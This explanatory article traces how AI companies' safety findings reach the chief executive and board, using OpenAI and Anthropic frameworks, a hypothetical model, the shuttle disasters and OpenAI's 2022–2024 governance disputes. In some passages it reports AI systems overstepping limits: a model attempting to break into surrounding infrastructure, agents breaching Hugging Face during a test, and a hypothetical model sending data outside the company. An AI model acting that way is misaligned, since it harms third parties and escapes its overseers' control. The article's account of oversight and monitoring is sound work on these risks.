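# How safety requirements reach the chief executive and board of an AI company

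## What is the safety function of an AI company, and what does it need from the chief executive?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company's safety function is the group of people whose job is to find, assess and reduce the dangers of its AI systems. They can establish that a model is dangerous, but they usually cannot delay its release, stop its training or pay for a remedy, because those decisions belong to the chief executive and, above the chief executive, to the board of directors. The safety function therefore has to send its requirements up through the company and get an answer back.

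### Who does the work, and what they produce

Several kinds of specialist share the safety work. Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as its developers intend. Evaluators measure what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards staff build filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent harmful use. All this starts long before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the work into containing models in sealed-off environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once the company's own staff use them, and protecting against misuse once the public does.

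The boundaries of the safety function change considerably. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI from 2024 until a reorganisation in July 2026, covered both alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The head of preparedness, a post within the same organisation, develops threat models (accounts of how a particular harm could come about), runs capability tests and sets risk thresholds, according to a job listing reported by SiliconANGLE (2025). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the preparedness team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, though the disagreement may partly be over what counts as a team. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the leads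 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The safety function mostly produces documents. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk. Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this report goes further than a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, because it includes the company's reasons for proceeding. Safety staff also write incident reports and requirements.

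It helps to distinguish four kinds of message. A finding is a result. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when evaluators gave GPT-5.6 Sol some of the hardest tasks from a hacking test, with its production safeguards off, it tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of the runs. A concern is a judgement that something may be wrong, from people who cannot yet prove it. Anthropic (2026) published one in February about Claude Opus 4.6. It had determined that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

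A requirement is a statement of what the company must or must not do before work continues, and why. For example, OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can break into well-defended real systems unaided, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The same table gives the reason, which is that such a model could lead to catastrophe through military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own systems. Finally, an incident is something that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test.

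A chief executive can read a finding or a concern and do nothing without having refused anything, but a requirement forces a choice because work cannot properly continue until someone meets it or overrules it. If safety staff send a memo expressing a concern and think they have sent a requirement, they will wait for an answer that senior management doesn't know is expected.

### What the chief executive controls

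The board appoints the chief executive to run the company, and every other manager ultimately answers to the chief executive. Four of the chief executive's powers matter most to the safety function.

AI companies differ in who decides whether a model can be released. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing their most capable models and deciding what safeguards they need. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive shares the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and what development or release may follow, with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which "OpenAI Leadership" may approve or reject. Elsewhere it can be hard to tell who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety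 Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published rules of 12 companies and found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto.

Computing power is scarcer than money at AI companies. Tests, monitors and retraining use chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A head of safety probably could not impose that much overhead alone.

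The chief executive can also help with hiring for the safety function. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally advertised for a head of preparedness on social media in December 2025. The company had moved an earlier holder of the post, Aleksander Madry, to other work in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

The board's agenda is the least visible of the four. The chair usually sets it formally, but directors mostly discuss what management presents to them in papers it has written. A head of safety who has no standing right to address the directors needs an invitation from the chief executive.

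### What a board is

A board of directors is the small group with ultimate legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest. It does not manage the company day to day, and most outside directors have other jobs. For example, Anthropic announced the appointment to its board of Vas Narasimhan, who is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

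The board has more power than the chief executive but much less information. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve a Risk Report first, then send the board their decision, the report and colleagues' comments. The board itself has to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. As a remedy, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a unit of a kind familiar from other industries, which checks the company's risk controls, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

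In an ordinary company, the directors in turn answer mainly to the stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But as Anthropic explains, this form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The company therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors and whose appointees include Narasimhan. OpenAI instead has a Safety and Security Committee of directors that oversees leadership's decisions.

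### One model, from test result to release

Suppose a company is training a model named Heron. The numbers in this example are invented. At five points, information has to reach the company's leadership and an answer has to come back.

1. Week 1, the result. An evaluator tests the half-trained Heron against a well-defended web browser. In 20 attempts it finds and exploits an unknown flaw three times, which the company's previous model never managed. The head of safety tells the chief executive the same day what the team measured, how sure it is, and that a repeat will take four days and a block of chips that another team has booked. The chief executive has to show that the message has sunk in, and has to free the chips.

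2. Week 2, the requirement. The repeat gives four successes in 20. The head of safety now writes that training must stop at the next checkpoint until engineers have cut the training computers off from the internet, because a model with this skill could reach systems outside the company. The chief executive owes an acknowledgement by noon on Friday: a recorded answer that shows an understanding of the requirement and accepts it, refuses it or asks for more evidence. If noon passes in silence, a default action follows automatically, and training pauses. The chief executive accepts.

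3. Week 3, the resources. The job needs twelve engineers, and five have turned up. The head of safety has to report this, and the chief executive has to find seven more or agree to a later restart. This exchange is easy to skip, because everyone thinks Friday's answer settled the matter.

4. Week 10, the safeguards. Training is over. Heron's filters block most requests for attack code, but outside testers got round them in two days, and the safety function requires three more weeks of work before release. The chief executive refuses the delay and decides to launch on time, to 50 vetted security firms only. This is a risk acceptance, a decision by a named person to go ahead despite a stated danger, with reasons on record. The safety staff need that record back, because they now have to guard a launch they advised against and should know what would reopen the decision.

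5. Week 11, the board. The directors receive the test results, the safety function's advice and the chief executive's reasons for overriding it. They can let the decision stand, ask for more or stop the launch. If the papers arrive the day after the launch, stopping it is no longer one of the choices. Their answer should reach the head of safety as well as the chief executive.

OpenAI went through a sequence like this with its model Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. By the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and judged the strengthened safeguards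 sufficient. It released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders can follow the findings and measures fairly well, but not the exchange between the people involved, because OpenAI's August and 1 September announcements did not name who asked for the pause or who granted it.

### Three routes upward

Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority because the people handling it cannot or will not settle it. Heron's five exchanges all went through routine review, which follows a timetable and suits questions that can wait for a proper document. Anthropic's Risk Reports go through routine review too. In-house experts draft them, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

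Other matters cannot wait. Suppose that at three in the morning in week 2, a monitor shows Heron sending data to a computer outside the company. The person on duty needs the authority to stop the run before waking somebody senior. They then send up a short report of what happened, what has stopped and what may still be running. Within the hour, they must be told who is in charge and what has been decided about the company's other runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a roughly similar process for urgent incidents. An alarm may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge its severity, notify the right internal teams, contain the damage, look for the cause and check whether the law obliges the company to report it.

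Staff who disagree with a safety decision need a way to object outside routine review. If the evaluator who ran Heron's first test thinks the week 10 decision is a serious mistake, routine review can't help further, because the chief executive has already answered. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the safety policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. OpenAI's employees can report possible violations of its framework, or concerns about how the company is carrying it out, under a separate policy on raising concerns.

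Channels like these are better suited to reporting a broken rule than a bad decision. Heron's evaluator alleges no breach, because the chief executive had the authority to accept the risk. For that kind of disagreement, Anthropic's more modest provision for sending staff comments with each Risk Report may be more useful. Its weakness is that the comments reach the board only after they have gone to the people who decide.

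### What it means for the two to be aligned

In AI research, alignment is the task of making a model behave as humans intend. A chief executive and a safety function are aligned, in a more modest sense, when they understand the danger in the same way, a decision about it is on record, and the resources match that decision.

None of this obliges the chief executive to agree. When Heron's chief executive overruled the safety staff in week 10, the two sides could still have been aligned if the chief executive could explain the testers' trick about as well as the testers could, had written down why a limited launch was worth the risk, and had funded the monitoring it needed. In week 3 they were not aligned, even though nobody disagreed, because seven engineers were missing. Promises of resources deserve suspicion too. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023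 and, according to The Next Web, dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders had left.

A shared understanding is harder to check than a signature or a headcount. One reasonable test is whether the person accepting a risk can say what would change the decision. OpenAI has made a similar written commitment. When it judges a model's risks acceptable, it will document the justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would expect that justification to fail.

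A reckless chief executive could meet this standard by fully understanding a danger, signing for it and funding the monitoring, and still release the model. No definition of alignment will prevent that. But a board can find and reverse a decision recorded with a name, a date and reasons, which it can't do with a warning that nobody answered.

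## Why do warnings fail to reach the top of an organisation, or change nothing when they do?

A warning can fail because nobody voices it, because someone on the way up softens or stops it, or because it reaches the top and nobody acts on it. Each failure needs a different remedy. Encouraging staff to speak up won't help if middle managers withhold bad news, and letting staff report directly to the chief executive won't help if the chief executive has stopped worrying about the problem. Most of the evidence, including the official inquiries into two space shuttle accidents, comes from outside the AI industry.

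### Silence

People dislike passing on bad news even when it isn't their fault and nobody will punish them for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude other explanations, such as the recipient's past treatment of the messenger, whether the two expected to deal with each other again, and any reward or punishment for delivering the message. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) described the effect as a robust finding.

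People are also reluctant to pass bad news to strangers. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, more cards came back when the message was good news for the recipient than when it was bad. But the difference appeared only when the message was important, and important warnings are the ones that most need to get through for safety.

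Employees deciding whether to raise a concern also have to consider their boss and their career. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time business students who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise something important with their superiors. Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, ten thought speaking up would be pointless, and nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. One man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". The sample is small and the interviewers asked specifically about silence, so the reasons are more useful than the exact proportions. A policy against retaliation addresses only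 one of these reasons, which was not the most common.

Managers can probably make some difference to how freely employees speak up. Psych Safety summarises a study of a restaurant chain, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007), which first surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager and how freely they spoke up. It then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Speaking up was more consistently linked to a manager's openness, roughly a willingness to listen and take ideas seriously, than to an inspiring style of leadership. The link held after accounting for differences in employees' personalities, although a survey like this can't prove that openness was the cause.

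More recent work suggests that speaking up and staying silent have different main causes. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) combined earlier studies with their own six-month panel. As Psych Safety summarises their results, people speak up mainly when they expect to have an effect, and hold things back mainly when they lack psychological safety, the belief that they can speak without being punished or humiliated. *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis of research on employee silence, found a similar pattern. An AI company could therefore make its researchers feel safe and still hear little from them, because they have concluded that nothing they say will move the launch date.

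A good relationship with the boss may not help either, so a chief executive who trusts a friendly head of safety to mention anything serious may be mistaken. MacMillan et al. (2020) expected employees who got on well with their leader to send more information about threats, but found that they sent less. Employees of higher rank, or with a strong focus on preventing losses, were more likely to give such messages priority.

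### Filtering

After someone raises a warning, managers still have to pass it up the organisation. In a review of earlier research, Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down the negative parts of what they told their superiors. The evidence is inconsistent, but people who badly want promotion or who distrust their supervisor seem most likely to do this. The desire for promotion matters here because ambitious people tend to become the managers who must pass warnings on.

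In 2004 the sociologist Ron Westrum proposed a typology of organisations based on how they treat information. As *The case for change* outlines it, pathological organisations hide information, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. In a bureaucratic organisation, a warning can disappear without anyone wanting to suppress it. The typology does not measure how many warnings each type of organisation loses.

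A warning can fail to reach the top even when each person who receives it is likely to pass it on. Suppose it must pass through five people, each of whom passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

If the company adds a second, independent chain of five, the warning fails only if both chains fail, so it arrives with probability 1 − (0.67 × 0.67), or about 55%. Keeping the first chain and instead giving the safety staff a single direct line to the chief executive that works with probability 0.8 helps far more, raising the figure to 1 − (0.67 × 0.2), or about 87%. With the original chain alone, training every manager to pass on warnings with probability 0.9 would raise the figure only to 59%.

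The 0.8 is invented, and it may be too high for the first step, in which the person who notices the problem has to report it. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) cites earlier research in which people raised about 44% of safety concerns. With that figure for the first step and 0.8 for the other four, a warning gets through a single chain only about 18% of the time.

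The calculation for two chains also assumes that one chain's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Inside one company this is rarely true. Managers in both chains may own the same shares, work towards the same launch date and look to the same chief executive for guidance. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. If the second chain fails every time the first does, the chance that a warning arrives drops from 55% back to 33%. A direct line is less affected by this. Even if its failures overlap with the chain's as much as possible, the warning still arrives 80% of the time.

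A direct line doesn't protect against a fall in people's willingness to pass on bad news. Suppose that in the week before a big launch, the same pressure cuts everyone's willingness from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Route to the top | Ordinary week (0.8 per step) | Launch week (0.5 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of five | 33% | 3% |
| Two independent chains of five | 55% | 6% |
| One chain of five and a direct line | 87% | 52% |

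The direct line is still much the best of the three, but it now works only about half the time. A company that tests its channels in a quiet month will misjudge how well they work. In the model, a warning either arrives or doesn't, but real warnings often arrive in a weaker form.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the night before the launch from the testimony of the people involved.

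NASA numbered its levels of authority from IV at the bottom to I at the top. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, was at Level IV, and the project managers at NASA's Marshall centre were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, was at Level I.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight, and engineers later found blackened grease between them, a sign that gas had got past the first seal. Thiokol raised its concerns with Marshall in a call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only that the contractor had questions. Reinartz later confirmed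 to a commissioner that he had decided not to escalate the matter to Level II.

In a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. One Marshall official said he was appalled. Others on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold might not be the cause. An engineer, Roger Boisjoly, replied that the damage had been much worse on the cold flight, but when asked to quantify the danger, he didn't have the data.

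Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch. Lund later told the Commission that the company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it had somehow ended up trying, and failing, to prove that the motor would not work.

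At about 11:30 pm Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, told Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the used boosters promptly. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered a Level III issue that his team had resolved. At five the next morning Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had ended in favour of launching. Lucas did not pass this on to Aldrich or Moore because, he explained, "That is not the reporting channel."

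Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and Reinartz and Mulloy admitted that they had not told Aldrich. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is much less certain, because it is a judgement about what might have happened, and the decision-makers had every reason to encourage it after the accident.

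NASA's other channels also failed. A group of Thiokol and Marshall engineers had tested the seals during 1985 with growing alarm, but Aldrich's office was not in their reporting line. Projects also had to log every flight anomaly and send it to Aldrich, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it. Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. These channels all depended on Marshall and its contractor, though they would have looked like separate routes to the top on an organisation chart. The Commission criticised Marshall's management for tending to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally.

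### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Cockpit recordings are unusually good evidence of what happens after someone speaks up. Noort and colleagues coded transcripts from 172 air accidents and found that the crew had voiced safety concerns in all but two. The researchers then checked whether anyone ignored the concern, rejected it, agreed or acted in the next three turns of conversation. In 82 accidents the crew always responded well, while in 33 they repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. On one flight that ended in a stall, the flight engineer warned twice that the plane was losing speed, but the rest of the crew were busy looking for a light that marked the way to the runway.

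These transcripts come only from accidents. Flights that landed safely because a warning worked aren't in the data, so Noort and colleagues can't tell us how often speaking up succeeds. They do show that it often isn't enough. Listening isn't always enough either. In one of the 82 accidents, the first officer reported engine trouble and the crew took it seriously, but the engines had already taken in ice and nobody could fix them. Poor listening was also associated with less speaking up in the rest of the transcript, but the effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation.

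Pandolfo (2025) later analysed 412 aviation incidents in *Safety listening* and found that good responses to a concern helped crews regain an accurate picture of their situation, which made the outcome less severe. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) also list possible responses to a concern, and their list is useful well beyond aviation. They count both doing what the speaker asks and declining to do it as action, whereas dismissing a concern or listening only for show counts as not engaging with it. For example, a chief executive who hears out the head of safety, refuses the requested delay and records the reasons has declined, while one who thanks the head of safety for the memo and moves on has probably only listened for show.

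Leaders can also stop reacting to a warning they have heard many times without anything going wrong. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, no harm follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. This can happen without anyone hiding anything or knowingly breaking a rule. Vaughan developed the idea from the shuttle's O-rings, which had eroded on several flights that returned safely. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost another shuttle after its standards had slipped in a similar way.

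### Columbia's missing pictures

The original design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris, but its insulating foam did so from the beginning. After the first flight, in 1981, engineers had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) cites photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures existed. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA's staff came to see the foam loss as a maintenance job to finish before the next flight.

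In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the external tank near one of the struts that joined it to the shuttle. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged the agency to solve the problem or prove it harmless before flying again. Managers instead asked the tank project to investigate and report by 5 December, even though the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They then let the deadline slip until after the following mission, by Columbia.

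The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. According to NASA (2011), a piece of foam up to 27 inches long came off 81.7 seconds later and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Engineers who saw the film wanted military satellites to photograph the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now reports that NASA engineers or managers asked for images three times, and that the accident investigation board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that the leader of the mission management team knew of none of the three requests. NASA officially withdrew one of them, and a senior official at its headquarters turned down an Air Force surveillance agency's offer of help. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew.

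Columbia's engineers did raise concerns, and filtering only partly explains why managers did not act on them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that management's belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle, and the need to keep to the schedule, outweighed those concerns. A manager who already believes that foam is harmless has little reason to pursue a request for photographs. NASA's safety organisation might have pressed the point, but the investigation board found that its silence had undermined the checks and balances it existed to provide. NASA later gave its staff a formal route for dissent.

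Pictures might not have saved the crew. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have shown the damage, according to CBS News. The Board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the astronauts home, but it depended on somebody finding the hole in time.

### How far does this carry over to AI companies?

None of these studies observed an AI company, and I-beams of evidence from restaurants and cockpits can bear only so much weight.

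The percentages in particular should not be applied outside the settings they came from. The reluctance to pass on bad news is more likely to carry over to AI companies, since it appeared among strangers in several countries and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers would be free of it.

In some ways, it should be easier to get a warning to the top of an AI company. If only two people stand between an evaluator and the chief executive, and each passes on a warning with probability 0.8, it arrives 64% of the time. Researchers whose skills are in demand may also worry less about losing their jobs. But the people in the 2003 interviews worried more about their reputations and relationships than about retaliation, and a good job market doesn't remove those fears.

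The cockpit research is harder to apply to a chief executive. A captain who ignores a warning is on the same plane as the person who gave it, and may have only seconds to respond. A chief executive usually has days or weeks, long enough to ask for a second test, but must also consider competitors and investors.

Normalisation may well be worse in AI. NASA's standards slipped even though it had a written rule against shedding debris and could count the damaged tiles after each flight. AI companies release models often, and each release that passes without disaster makes the next warning a little easier to discount. Their thresholds can also depend on judgement, as Anthropic acknowledged when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and thresholds of that kind can shift without anyone noticing.

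Hindsight is also a problem, because official inquiries study warnings that turned out to be right, not false alarms. Safety staff who raise many concerns will be wrong about some of them, so a chief executive who refuses a request hasn't necessarily failed to listen.

Boisjoly's difficulty probably applies best to AI companies. He had seen a worrying pattern in a few flights but could not quantify the danger. An evaluator who has watched a model break into a browser three times in 20 attempts is in much the same position. Those three successes are a good reason to wait if the company has to show that the model is safe enough to release, but they will almost never be enough if the evaluator has to prove that the model will cause a disaster.

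## What happened between OpenAI's chief executive, its safety staff and its board from 2022 to 2024?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it and that this had hindered its work. He returned as chief executive five days later. The dismissal followed about a year of smaller disputes over who had reviewed which model and what the directors had heard about it. No official inquiry has reconstructed these events as the shuttle commissions did for NASA, and much of the detailed evidence comes from a competitor's lawsuit.

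### Evidence from a lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, former executives and directors testified in person or through depositions, which are interviews recorded under oath before a trial. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge told jurors to treat the depositions like live testimony and not to treat lawyers' questions as facts.

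The verdict settled almost nothing about what happened inside the company, because the jurors never reached the merits. After deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Even if the jurors had reached the merits, they could have ruled for either side on the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without deciding whether Altman had misled his colleagues about safety. Musk said he would appeal.

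The remaining evidence is testimony, and most of the witnesses had something at stake. Altman was defending his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were defending their decision to dismiss him. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also runs a competitor, but he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a good reason not to damage the company.

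### The test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, built OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft says in a document on its safety policies that they set up the DSB's processes in 2021. A model that crossed agreed capability thresholds was to be reviewed before its first release or its use in either company's products.

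In 2022 an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before the DSB had approved it. In February 2023, after a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation in which the Bing chatbot professed love for him, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across the chatbot months earlier. Semafor noted that Microsoft had not at first revealed the test. The missing approval became public in 2024, when a former OpenAI employee told the New York Times about it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), recalled in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had denied the story and then reversed itself. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified about the episode at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under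 the microscope*, but said that the model itself had not posed a huge risk.

The facts are fairly well established, and the danger was probably small. The episode matters because the DSB existed to review models before public use, and one of the two companies that ran it went ahead without that review. Microsoft's policy document says the DSB's process covered GPT-4. That is accurate, but readers would not learn from it that some of the public had used an early version first.

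Microsoft ran the test, so the complaint against Altman concerns what he told his directors about it. The fullest account is a press report, Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. According to the report, an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned in the meeting. If that is right, the board learned by chance, from an employee, that a safety review had failed.

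### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to live notes from the trial by Lopatto (2026). She said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence adds less than a second neutral witness's would.

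Toner complained that nobody told her about the ChatGPT launch, and OpenAI has disputed the importance of this more than the fact. In a reply to her in The Economist in May 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, pointed out that ChatGPT had started as a research project and used GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it does not address her complaint.

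Both accounts could easily be true. Management may have thought it was adding a chat interface to an old model, and companies don't usually tell their directors about that. But a board that hears only what management considers important depends on management to predict what will be important, and ChatGPT turned out to be the most consequential product the company had released.

### Murati's check with the lawyer

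In her deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need a safety review by the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she then went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

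The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Sutskever wrote a memo for the board that autumn with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer called it "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him about that section in October 2025.

Sutskever's memo does not independently corroborate Murati's story. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, every screenshot in that section of the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but realised in hindsight that he had not known. That leaves Murati as the only first-hand witness. Her evidence that Altman told her something false is serious, but he could have misstated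 the lawyer's opinion through carelessness. Altman's replies in court were more general. He said he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo reminded him that business associates had called him a liar, he answered that he had heard people say that.

At the trial, Molo also put a more damaging version of the story to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. But the claim that there was no review was a lawyer's premise, and it contradicts Murati's sworn account that the model did go through one.

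Murati checked Altman's claim in one conversation with the company's top lawyer, whose opinion he had cited. It helped that she was senior enough to question the lawyer and then insist on a review whatever the answer. A junior evaluator would probably have accepted the chief executive's word that the lawyers had cleared a model.

### The dismissal as a dispute over information

Sutskever, who sat on the board, testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In 2023 he took his concerns to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who asked him for evidence. Sutskever, who believed the board should dismiss Altman, produced a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives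 against one another. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

The directors' complaint was that they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, not that he had released a dangerous model. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified to "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what he told it, and described repeated crises caused by his behaviour.

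Toner had been more specific outside court, saying on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, Fortune (2024) reported. Hagey describes a possible example. In this account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. This is a press account of a private meeting, but if it is accurate, it is the clearest case in this story of a false safety report reaching the board.

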